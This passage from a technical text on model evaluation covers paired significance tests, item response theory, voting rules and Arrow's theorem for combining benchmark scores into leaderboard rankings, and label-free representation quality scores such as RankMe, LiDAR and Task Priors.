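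One model's results are a poor standard for judging another model. *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a dataset that lists each patent's nearest neighbours according to an embedding model used by the US patent office. A different model could find equally relevant patents and still score badly, because the score measures how closely its results match those of the patent office's model.

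Comparing the queries on which models fail avoids this problem. Velev and Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, tested 33 retrieval systems on seven datasets and compared where each failed. The failures differed between individual models and between families of systems, which they see as a sign that retrieval could still improve. One model may therefore succeed on some queries where another fails.

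### Reworded and reordered inputs

"Consistency" can also mean that a single model gives the same answer when the input changes but its meaning doesn't. Measuring this requires only the model's answers to two versions of each input, not the correct answers.

Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, tested language models on tasks that involve identifying how two texts are related. One of these, QNLI, is to predict whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They put the label "Question:" or "Sentence:" in front of each text and fine-tuned the models on these inputs. They then swapped the two texts along with their labels, which leaves the meaning unchanged.

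| Model | Accuracy | Same answer after swapping | Same answer with brackets instead of colons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-large | 94.7% | 55.4% | 99.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.1% | 81.8% | 99.0% |
| People | 85.5% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The two models are almost equally accurate, but Electra-large changes its answer on nearly half of the instances when the order changes. With only two possible answers, random answers would change about half the time. The models were fine-tuned on only one order, so they may have learned to rely on position, and training on both orders might have helped. The figures show that accuracy can hide this weakness, but the models are too old to show how common it is today.

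Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy. On another task, swapping the two sentences never changed Electra-small's answer, because the model labelled every pair as equivalent.

An embedding model that processes each text separately and treats both alike can't fail this test, because cosine similarity is the same in either order. Its results can still change when a query is reworded. An evaluator can measure the model's stability by rewording each query and computing the Jaccard similarity between the two lists of results, the same measure used to compare two models.

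### A paired test for two models

A significance test of whether model A is better than model B on a task should use the fact that both models answered the same instances. Suppose that out of 1,000 instances, both models are right on 760, both are wrong on 140, only A is right on 60, and only B is right on 40. A then scores 82% and B 80%.

McNemar's test ignores the 900 instances on which the models have the same result. If the models were equally good, each of the other 100 would be as likely to favour A as B. With n_A instances won only by A and n_B won only by B, the statistic is

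χ² = (n_A − n_B)² / (n_A + n_B) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.046, just under the conventional 5% limit. The formula is an approximation, and the exact calculation, which treats the 100 instances as coin tosses, gives 0.057. Either value is weak evidence because it is so close to the limit.

A test that treated the scores as coming from two separate samples of 1,000 instances would give a p-value of about 0.25. It would be less sensitive than a paired test because it would count differences in difficulty between instances as noise, even though both models were tested on the same ones. Pairing helps more when the models disagree less often. If only A had been correct on 210 instances and only B on 190, the gap would still be two points, but the statistic would be 1.0 and the p-value 0.32. Telling two models apart therefore takes fewer instances when they make similar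 mistakes.

McNemar's test applies only to results that are either right or wrong. For retrieval scores such as nDCG@10, an evaluator can take the difference between the two models on each query and apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with queries in place of datasets. A significant result from either test holds only for the task tested, since neither accounts for variation between tasks.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

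McNemar's test gives every instance on which the models differ the same weight. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, instead estimates how hard and how informative each instance is. In a common version, the probability that a model gets an instance right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the instance's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 1, and an instance has a difficulty of 0.5. If a is 0.5, their chances are 44% and 56%, so the result is weak evidence of which model is better. If a is 3, their chances are 18% and 82%.

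An evaluator estimates all these numbers together from a table that records which models got which instances right. The estimates can then shorten a test:

1. Fit the formula to the results of many models on the full test.
2. Calculate how much information each instance gives about models of the relevant ability, which is a²P(1 − P).
3. Keep the instances with the most information, and run new models only on those.
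4. Estimate a new model's ability from its answers, use the formula to predict its chance on each omitted instance, and combine the two into an estimate of the full score.

An instance gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and close to none when nearly every model gets it right or wrong. At their most informative points, one instance with a discrimination of 3 gives as much information as 36 instances with a discrimination of 0.5. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred well-matched instances with a discrimination of 1.5 give a standard error of 0.13, about an eighth of the distance between the two models above. An adaptive test picks each new instance based on the answers so far.

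These savings depend on accurate estimates of how well each instance discriminates between models. If the original results come from only a dozen models, some instances will seem to discriminate well by luck, and the selection will favour them. The shortened test will then be less precise than the formula predicts.

A larger problem is that the formula assumes each model has a single ability. As long as every discrimination is positive, the model with the higher θ gets a better chance on every instance, so the formula cannot describe two models with different strengths. For example, the supervised network of Ericsson and colleagues beats DeepCluster-v2 on Pets but loses to it on Cars. If a test combined the two datasets, one network would get the higher ability, and the formula would predict that it does better on both pets and cars.

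One remedy is to give each model more than one ability, for example by replacing a(θ − b) with a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d, where a₁ and a₂ weight the two abilities for that instance and d reflects its difficulty. This needs more data, because each instance has three numbers to estimate. A simpler check is to estimate abilities separately for each subgroup of instances. If the order of the models changes between subgroups by more than the margins of error, a single ability isn't enough.

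### What to inspect

It helps to compare models on subgroups of examples first, because differences between models tend to cluster. In *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023) compared 466 pairs of networks trained on ImageNet. Even when the weaker network was as much as 20 percentage points less accurate, there were about 2% of all images that it classified correctly and the stronger one didn't. For a network with random weights, the figure was only about 0.03%. The images that only the weaker network classified correctly were concentrated in a small number of classes, which tended to be related in meaning.

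For each subgroup, such as a language, a document type or a range of text lengths, an evaluator can count the instances that only A gets right and those that only B gets right. If the models differ on only ten instances in a subgroup, even an eight-to-two split has an exact p-value of 0.11, and only a split of at least nine to one falls below 0.05. With many subgroups, the evaluator also has to correct for the number of comparisons, for example with Bonferroni's method.

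Hard instances, which most models get wrong, are worth reading because some of them are mislabeled. A label is most suspect when several strong models give the same "wrong" answer. A person still has to check it, because the models in the Colombian law test also shared many real mistakes. Instances with negative discrimination, on which better models do worse, deserve the same check. If the label is right, the instance may depend on an ability that the overall score doesn't measure.

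The remaining cases to read are those that the better model gets wrong and the weaker one gets right. In the example for McNemar's test, replacing B with A corrects 60 answers but introduces 40 new errors. An average gain of two points may not justify the switch if those 40 include the documents that matter most. If most of the 40 are of one kind, such as scanned invoices, B may be the better model for that kind. Testing this requires a fresh sample of those documents, because the idea came from the original 40.

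## Combining task scores into one ranking

A leaderboard's maintainers need an aggregation rule to turn a score matrix into one ranking of models. The choice of rule matters most when the leading models are strong on different tasks. For the five image networks in the first score matrix, three common rules give three different orders, and the supervised network comes fourth, second or first depending on the rule.

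### Three rules, three rankings

The mean score is the average of a model's scores over all tasks, and the mean rank is the average of its ranks. Pairwise majority compares models two at a time, and model A beats model B if A scores higher on more tasks than B does. The table shows the results of each rule on ImageNet, Cars and Pets, with the resulting places in brackets.

| Model | Mean score | Mean rank | Rivals beaten by majority |
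|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster-v2 | 74.39 (1) | 2.00 (1) | 3 of 4 (2) |
| BYOL | 73.27 (2) | 3.00 (tied 3) | 2 of 4 (3) |
| SwAV | 72.32 (3) | 3.00 (tied 3) | 1 of 4 (4) |
| Supervised | 71.19 (4) | 2.33 (2) | 4 of 4 (1) |
| SimCLR-v2 | 68.93 (5) | 4.67 (5) | 0 of 4 (5) |

The supervised network ranks fourth by mean score because of Cars. Scores on Cars span 13.7 points, compared with 5.5 on ImageNet and 6.7 on Pets. The supervised network beats DeepCluster-v2 by about two points on each of the other tasks but trails it by 13.7 on Cars, so its mean is lower.

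A point of accuracy on Cars isn't necessarily worth the same as a point on Pets. If we convert the accuracies to log-odds before averaging, the supervised network moves up to third. If we instead divide each task's scores by their standard deviation, so that all three tasks have the same spread, it moves up to second. But the standard deviation depends on which models are in the comparison, so adding a model can change the order of the others.

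Ranks avoid the problem of units but discard the size of every gap. Pairwise majority discards even more, because it doesn't count how many other models lie between the two being compared. The supervised network beats every rival on ImageNet and Pets, so it wins all four comparisons by two tasks to one, even though it comes last on Cars.

The mean suits someone who expects a mix of tasks like those in the suite and benefits equally from a one-point gain on any of them. The majority rule shows which of two models is more likely to do better on a task picked at random from the suite. Neither rule can make up for a poor choice of tasks. DeepCluster-v2 beats the supervised network on ten of the 11 many-shot datasets, and both rules rank it higher.

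### Borda count, win rate and MTEB

Many leaderboards use the Borda count, which gives a model one point for every rival it beats on every task. With n models, the best on a task gets n − 1 points and the worst gets none. If R_i is model i's rank sum over m tasks, then without ties

B_i = mn − R_i and win rate = B_i / (m(n − 1))

A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with rivals that it wins. DeepCluster-v2 has 9 of 12 possible Borda points, a win rate of 75%, and the supervised network has 8, or 67%. Borda count, win rate and mean rank always give the same order because all three depend only on the sum of a model's ranks.

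MTEB's original leaderboard ranked models by mean score. Enevoldsen and colleagues rank models on its multilingual successor by Borda count and also report mean scores. On the 132 multilingual tasks, multilingual-mpnet-base is sixth of 12 models with 830 points, ahead of multilingual-e5-small with 784. By mean score, mpnet-base drops to eighth with 52.0, while e5-small has 55.5. Mpnet-base has the highest average of the 12 on pair classification, but it scores only 39.8 on retrieval, where the best model reaches 58.3. Large losses like this lower a mean more than a Borda count. For search, the retrieval column is therefore a better guide than either overall ranking.

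### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable demands. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. It covers every rule that uses only the order of the models on each task. The demands are:

- The rule produces a consistent overall ranking for any combination of task rankings.
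- If A beats B on every task, A ranks above B overall.
- No single task settles the overall order regardless of the other tasks.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B, and not on which other models take part. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With at least three models and three tasks, no rule meets all four conditions. The Borda count and its equivalents fail the last one. Pairwise majority meets it but sometimes fails to produce a ranking, because model A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

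The theorem doesn't apply to the mean score because the mean uses the size of the gaps between scores. Adding a model doesn't change any other model's mean, so existing models stay in the same order. But the mean assumes that points are comparable across tasks. When they aren't, the task with the widest spread of scores can nearly determine the ranking, as Cars does here.

Arrow's theorem proves only that some combination of rankings defeats every rule. How often real suites contain such combinations is a separate question.

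### How a new model can reorder two others

Zhang and Hardt illustrate the problem with nine tasks and three models, to which they add a fourth, D:

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5 to 7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8 and 9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before model D is added, A has ten wins, six against B and four against C. B also has ten, three against A and seven against C. Zhang and Hardt divide each model's wins by nine tasks times three models, so A and B tie at 10/27 and C has 7/27. D then loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six. Dividing by nine tasks times four models now gives B 19/36 and A 16/36, so B leads, although the order of A, B and C is the same on every task as before.

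The paper prints 17/36 for A, which must be a slip. Four models make six pairs, and each pair has one winner on each of the nine tasks, so the wins must add up to 54. They do if A has 16 wins, B has 19, C has 9 and D has 10. The conclusion is the same either way.

This example only breaks a tie, but the image networks show a reversal. When only the supervised network, SwAV and DeepCluster-v2 are compared, the supervised network has the best mean rank, 1.67 against 2.00 for DeepCluster-v2. Adding BYOL and SimCLR-v2 leaves DeepCluster-v2's ranks unchanged, because both score below it on all three tasks. But both beat the supervised network on Cars, where it drops from third to fifth. Its mean rank worsens to 2.33, which puts DeepCluster-v2 first.

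Such additions don't affect pairwise majority voting, but it gives no winner on the nine tasks. A beats B by six tasks to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four, so each model loses to one of the others.

### Diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt then compared the diversity of real suites with their sensitivity. Diversity is the disagreement between tasks (1 − W). Sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that a computer search can produce without changing the order of the models on any task.

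For suites that average scores, the search adds label noise. If a fraction α_j of task j's labels stays intact and the rest become random, every model's score moves towards the score for guessing, p_j:

new score = α_j s_ij + (1 − α_j) p_j

The models keep their order on the task, but the gaps between them shrink by the factor α_j. Since p_j is the same for every model, adding noise affects the ranking in the same way as weighting the task by α_j. For example, replacing three quarters of the labels in Cars with random ones would put the supervised network first by mean score.

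They tested seven suites of this kind, GLUE, SuperGLUE, VTAB, MTEB, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and gave exact results for three of them:

| Suite | Models | Diversity | Pairs reversed in the worst case | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

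The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 with sensitivity measured as the share of reversed pairs, and 0.77 with it measured as the largest move. The plots also include ImageNet split into 20 groups of classes and two artificial suites, one with a single task copied 100 times and one with random scores. The artificial suites are at the extremes by construction, so they probably raise the 0.96 correlation if it includes them.

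Some of the correlation between diversity and sensitivity would exist in any data, because no choice of weights can change the overall order when all tasks rank the models alike. If tasks disagree because users' needs differ, the ranking ought to depend on the weights, so high sensitivity is a reason to distrust the single ranking but not the suite.

For suites that rank by win rate, the search keeps the top fifth of the models and looks for the subset of the rest that most changes the order of that top fifth when included. Across eleven such suites, the correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61 for reversed pairs and 0.50 for the largest move. In more than half of them, some model moved by at least half of the possible distance. However, seven of these suites compare only 26 image generators, so their top fifth is about five models and half of the possible distance is only two places.

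### How realistic is the worst case?

The search could scramble 99% of the labels on any task, and sometimes more, which amounts to letting one task count a hundred times as much as another. Nobody runs a benchmark this way, so the results show what an adversary could do and greatly overstate the effect of ordinary choices.

Zhang and Hardt also report results for milder changes, which are more useful. When at least half of every task's labels had to stay intact, the search still reversed 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one model by 45% of the possible distance. Two-to-one differences in weight are common in practice. For example, a suite with ten classification datasets and five clustering datasets gives classification twice the weight, even if its designers didn't intend it. The search still picks the most damaging combination of weights, so a typical combination would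 change the ranking less.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) tested how rankings change when models are added at random rather than by an adversary. The test started with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard, added the others one at a time in random order, and counted how often a new system changed the order of the existing ones. On average over 50 repetitions, 28 additions changed the Borda ranking about 8 times and the ranking from a rule based on majority wins about 3 times. They never changed the ranking by mean score. Under Borda, then, new models often reorder the existing ones as a leaderboard grows, although this test counts a swap between two neighbours the same as a change of leader.

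### When majority voting works

Arrow's first condition, that a rule must work for any combination of rankings, may be stricter than benchmarks need. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the rankings that guarantee a coherent result from pairwise majority. They combined rankings from different metrics instead of different tasks, ranking the models on one dataset by accuracy, by response time and by output length.

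The data come from HELM, a public evaluation of language models, and cover 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. On formal logic, a version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and then GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 is the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 is the briefest, followed by GPT-4 and then Qwen1.5. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two.

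They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. To test mean ranks, they took the 15 most accurate models on each subject and added one more. In 44 subjects, this reversed the order of two of the 15. In world history, adding a version of Llama-2 that was less accurate than all 15 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

The figure of 51 makes cycles seem more common than they are, because a subject counts if it has even one cycle among any three models on any three of six metrics. With 22 models, that allows up to 30,800 combinations. In a broader test with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority rule gave a coherent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

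Three patterns each rule out cycles, although the first two guarantee this only for an odd number of voters:

- Single-peaked rankings: the models can stand in a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every metric puts one whole group above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is on top.
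- Nearly identical rankings: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The guarantees also hold when the voters are tasks, so we can check whether they apply to the image networks. The supervised network is first on ImageNet, last on Cars and first on Pets, so on every task it ranks either above or below all four others. Among those four, SimCLR-v2 is always last. Of the remaining three, SwAV is first on ImageNet and last on the other two tasks, which leaves only two networks. The rankings are therefore group-separable, which guarantees that pairwise majority produces a coherent order.

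Gordienko and colleagues counted how often a pattern held on all 57 subjects. Single-peakedness held in 40.9% of the combinations of models and metrics, group separability in 34.7%, and near-identity in 13.2%. At least one of these patterns held in 46.5%. When all the metrics were versions of accuracy, single-peakedness held on every subject in 99% of combinations, which is unsurprising because those metrics differ only in how strictly they match the answer.

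Metrics that tend to favor different models are a better test. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, 39.8% of cases were single-peaked and 80.8% gave a coherent ranking, so the patterns are sufficient for a coherent ranking but far from necessary. The number of models matters too. Most sets had three to five models, and even random rankings of three models by three metrics are single-peaked 78% of the time. For the one set with nine models, 22.6% of cases with three metrics were single-peaked, but majority rule still gave a coherent ranking in 80% of the three-metric cases, compared with 14% for random rankings.

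It is still unclear whether rankings from different tasks combine as consistently as rankings from different metrics. Tasks of one type tend to rank models similarly, as versions of accuracy do, but a suite that mixes document search with clustering may produce disagreements more like those between accuracy and speed. Maintainers can test their own suite by checking every group of three models for a cycle, where A beats B on most tasks, B beats C, and C beats A.

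If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for one model that beats every other, since a cycle among lower-ranked models doesn't affect which model wins. If no such model exists, they recommend a shortlist: the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a repository of machine-learning results, ranking seven classifiers by accuracy and two measures of speed. Majority rule gave a full ranking on 40 datasets and a clear winner but no full ranking on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, it narrowed the seven classifiers to a shortlist.

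### Eight rules from voting theory

Borda and majority are two of many voting rules. Rofin and colleagues built a tool with eight of them, and the last column below shows the result of applying each to the five image networks.

| Rule | How it compares models | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Number of first places | Supervised |
| Borda | One point per rival beaten on each task | DeepCluster-v2 |
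| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on | Supervised |
| Threshold | Fewest last places, then fewest places in the bottom two, and so on | DeepCluster-v2 |
| Baldwin | Removes the model with the lowest Borda count, recounts, and repeats | Supervised |
| Condorcet | Beats every other model by majority | Supervised |
| Copeland | Majority wins minus majority losses | Supervised |
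| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat by majority | Supervised |

Six rules favour the supervised network and two favour DeepCluster-v2, but the last four rules add little to each other because they always agree when one model beats every other by majority. The rules differ mainly in how much a last place counts. Plurality counts only first places, while Threshold suits a user who wants to avoid bad results on any task. The supervised network loses under Threshold because of its result on Cars.

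The aggregation rule can matter even more on real leaderboards. In the GLUE results that Rofin and colleagues used, the human baseline ranked fifteenth by mean score but second under the plurality and Dowdall rules, because people had the best score on several tasks. So whether machines had clearly overtaken people on GLUE depended partly on the rule.

Plurality and minimax are better at picking a winner than at ranking every model. They left most of the 30 GLUE systems tied, while Borda left none tied. Majority-based rules have an advantage when scores are missing, because they can compare two models on the tasks both have completed. Rofin and colleagues deleted scores at random from GLUE and SuperGLUE, filling the gaps with medians to compute the mean. The ranking of the top systems changed less under Copeland's rule than under the mean.

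No experiment can show which rule for combining task scores is correct, because there is no true overall ranking to compare the results with. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing a rule by its properties.

### Publishing the profile instead

Maintainers can also leave the last step to the user. They publish each model's profile, meaning its scores on every task or task type, and let users set their own weights. For the image networks, the weight on Cars decides almost everything. If the other two tasks share the remaining weight equally, the supervised network comes first as long as Cars counts for less than this:

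| Rule | Limit on the weight of Cars |
|---|---|
| Mean score | 13% |
| Mean rank | 27% |
| Pairwise majority | 50% |

Above the limit, DeepCluster-v2 comes first. No choice of weights puts any of the other three networks alone in first place under these rules. A user who can't give exact weights but knows that recognising car models is a minor need, say 5% of the work, can still choose the supervised network with confidence. Longjohn and colleagues plot the winner for every weighting of VTAB's three groups, which lets users choose in the same way from results on a larger suite.

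Weights should apply to groups of tasks instead of single columns. Rofin and colleagues compared seven small language models on performance, efficiency and fairness, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. DeBERTa had the best average performance but used the most computing resources, and it didn't lead any ranking that took all three criteria into account. Users who agree on the weights can still get different winners, depending on how they combine the scores. DistilBERT came first when the researchers applied the weights to one combined Borda count, while ALBERT came first when they ranked the models within each group and then combined the three rankings.

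Choosing weights freely also lets developers favor a particular model. On SuperGLUE, 10 of the 22 systems could beat or match every rival by weighted majority under some weighting. T5 could do so only when two reading tasks each got half the weight and the others got none. A developer who tries weightings until their preferred model wins has shown very little, so the weights should come from the intended use and be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

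Few people can compare 50 models on 132 tasks by eye, so a single ranking is a reasonable way to discard models that are far behind. The ranking is least reliable for choosing between the last few candidates, but by then there are few enough models to compare their scores on each task directly.

### A reporting procedure

1. Publish the full score matrix, mark missing scores, and give margins of error.
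2. Choose the rule and the weights before looking at the results, and say which use they are meant to represent. State how the rule handles ties and missing scores.
3. Group tasks that rank models almost identically, so that duplicates don't get extra votes.
4. List the models that another model beats on every task. They can't win under any sensible weighting, and leaving them out makes the profile shorter. Here that removes BYOL and SimCLR-v2.
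5. Report the mean score, the mean rank and the majority comparisons side by side. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* did this with 15 schemes, but three simple rules are enough to expose a disagreement like the one over the supervised network.
6. Halve and double the weight of each task or group. Halving Cars leaves DeepCluster-v2 first by mean score and lifts the supervised network from fourth to third.
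7. If the ranking uses ranks or win rates, leave out each model in turn. Without either BYOL or SimCLR-v2, DeepCluster-v2 and the supervised network tie for first place by mean rank.
8. Check for majority cycles and report a shortlist if there is one at the top.
9. Resample the test examples and repeat the aggregation. When Gordienko and colleagues did this with accuracy, time and length, the winner still beat every rival in 87% of samples, but the complete ranking stayed the same in only 76%.
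10. If the leader changes in any of these checks, name the candidates and the condition that separates them. For the image networks, the report would recommend DeepCluster-v2 to users who need to recognise car models and the supervised network to users whose images are like those in ImageNet and Pets.

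## Estimating performance on tasks nobody has tested

Aggregation rules can only combine existing scores, but users keep bringing new tasks, often without labels. Some researchers therefore try to judge a representation from its vectors alone. Others define a probability distribution over possible tasks and calculate a model's expected performance. Both approaches take little compute but depend on assumptions about which tasks matter.

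### RankMe

Self-supervised training can fail through dimensional collapse, in which a network's vectors contain hundreds of numbers but vary along only a few directions. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, turn the degree of collapse into a score. Put the vectors of many unlabelled inputs in a table Z, with one row per input. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of this table measure how much the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. RankMe divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p_k, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

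RankMe(Z) = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), where p_k = σ_k / Σσ

The result is called the effective rank. It counts the directions that the vectors use, but gives weak directions less than full credit:

| Three singular values | Shares | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.45 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

Some theory supports this score, since features that span more dimensions give a linear probe a lower training error on average over all labellings. But that result is weak evidence about performance on real tasks and new examples, so the score needs experimental support.

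Garrido and colleagues tested 110 ResNet-50 networks trained with five self-supervised methods and different settings, such as the learning rate. During training, each network ends in a projector, which developers later discard. The RankMe score is computed from the projector's output and used to predict how well the vectors that enter the projector will perform. Choosing the settings with the highest RankMe score gave an average accuracy less than half a percentage point below that of settings chosen using ImageNet labels.

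Results for individual settings varied more. With accuracy measured on the projector's output, choosing the value of one DINO setting with RankMe gave an average of 52.6% over the datasets other than ImageNet, compared with 55.6% when choosing with labels. For one SimCLR setting, RankMe led to accuracy 1.7 points higher than labels did.

A high effective rank was necessary for good accuracy but didn't guarantee it. On Cars, the most accurate network trained with the VICReg method did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues advise using the score only to compare runs of the same method. The score is therefore useful to a developer tuning a model, but much less useful to someone choosing between published models from different developers.

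### LiDAR

Even a network with random weights can have a high effective rank, because the formula counts every direction in which vectors vary, useful or not. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, try to count only the directions that help to tell inputs apart:

1. Take unlabelled images, for example 1,000, and make 50 altered copies of each with the same alterations as in training. Treat each original image as a class of its own.
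2. Calculate Σ_b, the covariance of the class averages, and Σ_w, the covariance of the copies around their own class average. Add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ_w.
3. Form the matrix Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2) and apply the RankMe formula to its eigenvalues.

Suppose the class averages have a variance of 4 along each of two directions, so their effective rank is 2. Copies of the same image have a variance of 1 along the first direction and 8 along the second. The eigenvalues are 4/1 = 4 and 4/8 = 0.5, and LiDAR is 1.42. The second direction contributes little to LiDAR because copies of one image differ more along it than different images do.

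The values below are Kendall's tau between each score and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, among networks trained with the same method but different settings. I-JEPA and data2vec learn by predicting hidden parts of the input.

| Training method | RankMe | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid of settings | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.82 |
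| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.81 |

LiDAR is clearly better in four of the five rows. The row with random settings shows that a high tau doesn't guarantee a good choice of network. RankMe's tau of 0.83 means it orders only about 8% of pairs wrongly, yet the network it ranks first has an accuracy of 53.4%, while the best of the 20 networks reaches 69.0%. Calculating RankMe on altered copies raises its tau to 0.90 but leads to the same poor choice. The network LiDAR ranks first has an accuracy of 61.2% or 66.9%, depending on which of I-JEPA's two paired encoders supplies the vectors.

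Thilak and colleagues also found that LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy, especially for VICReg networks with long projector outputs. They caution that it is difficult to compare models trained with different methods, because the score depends on the alterations used in training, which vary by method.

### Label-free scores on published models

People who download models face the harder comparison, since their candidates differ in architecture and training and usually come without a projector. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested this case with 260 vision models, calculating RankMe on the vectors that users actually get. These are its Spearman correlations with linear-readout accuracy on four of their six main datasets:

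| Dataset | All 260 models | 64 ResNets | 55 vision transformers | 32 self-supervised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Flowers | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

RankMe predicts accuracy poorly across all models but fairly well within a single architecture. Even within an architecture, it may mostly reflect model size. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the length of the vectors, its correlation with accuracy among the ResNets became negative on all four datasets. Larger networks tend to have longer vectors and higher accuracy, so a user might learn nearly as much from the model's specifications.

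The most consistent score in their study was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the possibly curved surface where the vectors lie. A wire coiled through a room extends in three directions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1. Models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate. Across all models, the correlation was −0.76 on Flowers and −0.60 on CIFAR-100, but only −0.18 on Places and −0.21 on EuroSAT. The score therefore predicted accuracy best on tasks that resemble ordinary object recognition, which already have plenty of labelled benchmarks.

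Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IdEst*, estimate intrinsic dimension differently, by connecting the vectors with the shortest possible network of lines and measuring how its total length grows as they add vectors. Across 33 pretrained models, including CLIP-style ones, the estimate had a Spearman correlation of about −0.8 with linear-probe accuracy on four datasets, one of them of scenes. That corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about −0.6, which means the estimate would still rank roughly one pair of models in five in the wrong order. The better result on scenes may partly reflect the choice of models, because the intrinsic dimension that Arputharaj and colleagues measured also predicted accuracy on Places better among self-supervised models (−0.52).

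Developers of speech models have less evidence to go on. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) adapts RankMe to recordings and recommends it for monitoring training. But *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) points out that the earlier paper did not compare RankMe with the training loss, which developers already compute during training.

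### Task Priors: a distribution over tasks

Patel and Balestriero ask how well a model would do on average over many possible tasks, and how much its performance would vary between them. Their method, Task Priors, gives a formula for the distribution of tasks, which VTAB's designers had described only in words. A single score such as RankMe, by contrast, implies that one model is better for every task.

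The first step is to turn a labelling into a graph, where G_ij is 1 if instances i and j have the same label and 0 if they don't. The graph omits class names because they don't affect the best training error of a linear probe, which depends on the labels only through which instances share one.

The second step makes some graphs more probable than others. It needs a kernel K, a table with the similarity K_ij of every pair, usually taken from an existing model. The probability of a graph is proportional to

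exp(Σ G_ij K_ij / T)

Graphs that join similar instances therefore get more weight. The temperature T controls how much more. At a very high temperature, all graphs are about equally likely.

Because the exponent is a sum over pairs, the formula splits into a separate factor for each pair. A linked pair contributes e^(K_ij/T) and an unlinked pair contributes 1, so each link appears independently with probability

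sigmoid(K_ij/T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−K_ij/T))

Finally, the model under evaluation supplies its own table of similarities M. Its fit to a graph is the sum of M_ij over the linked pairs, which is high if the model places instances with the same label close together. With s_ij for the link probability, the fit has

mean = Σ M_ij s_ij and variance = Σ M_ij² s_ij (1 − s_ij)

No one has to train a probe or collect a label. The calculation covers every pair, so 8,192 images require about 67 million terms.

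### An example with three texts

This example compares two models on an invoice, a payment reminder and a recipe, with T = 0.3. Model A has the same similarities as the prior, while model B places the invoice near the recipe. The example counts each pair once and leaves out each text's similarity to itself, which is the same for both models.

| Pair | K | Link probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
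| Invoice and reminder | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Invoice and recipe | −0.9 | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reminder and recipe | −0.9 | 0.05 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Model A's mean fit is 0.6 × 0.88 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.44 using the unrounded probabilities, and its variance is 0.11. Model B's mean fit is −0.81 and its variance is 0.14.

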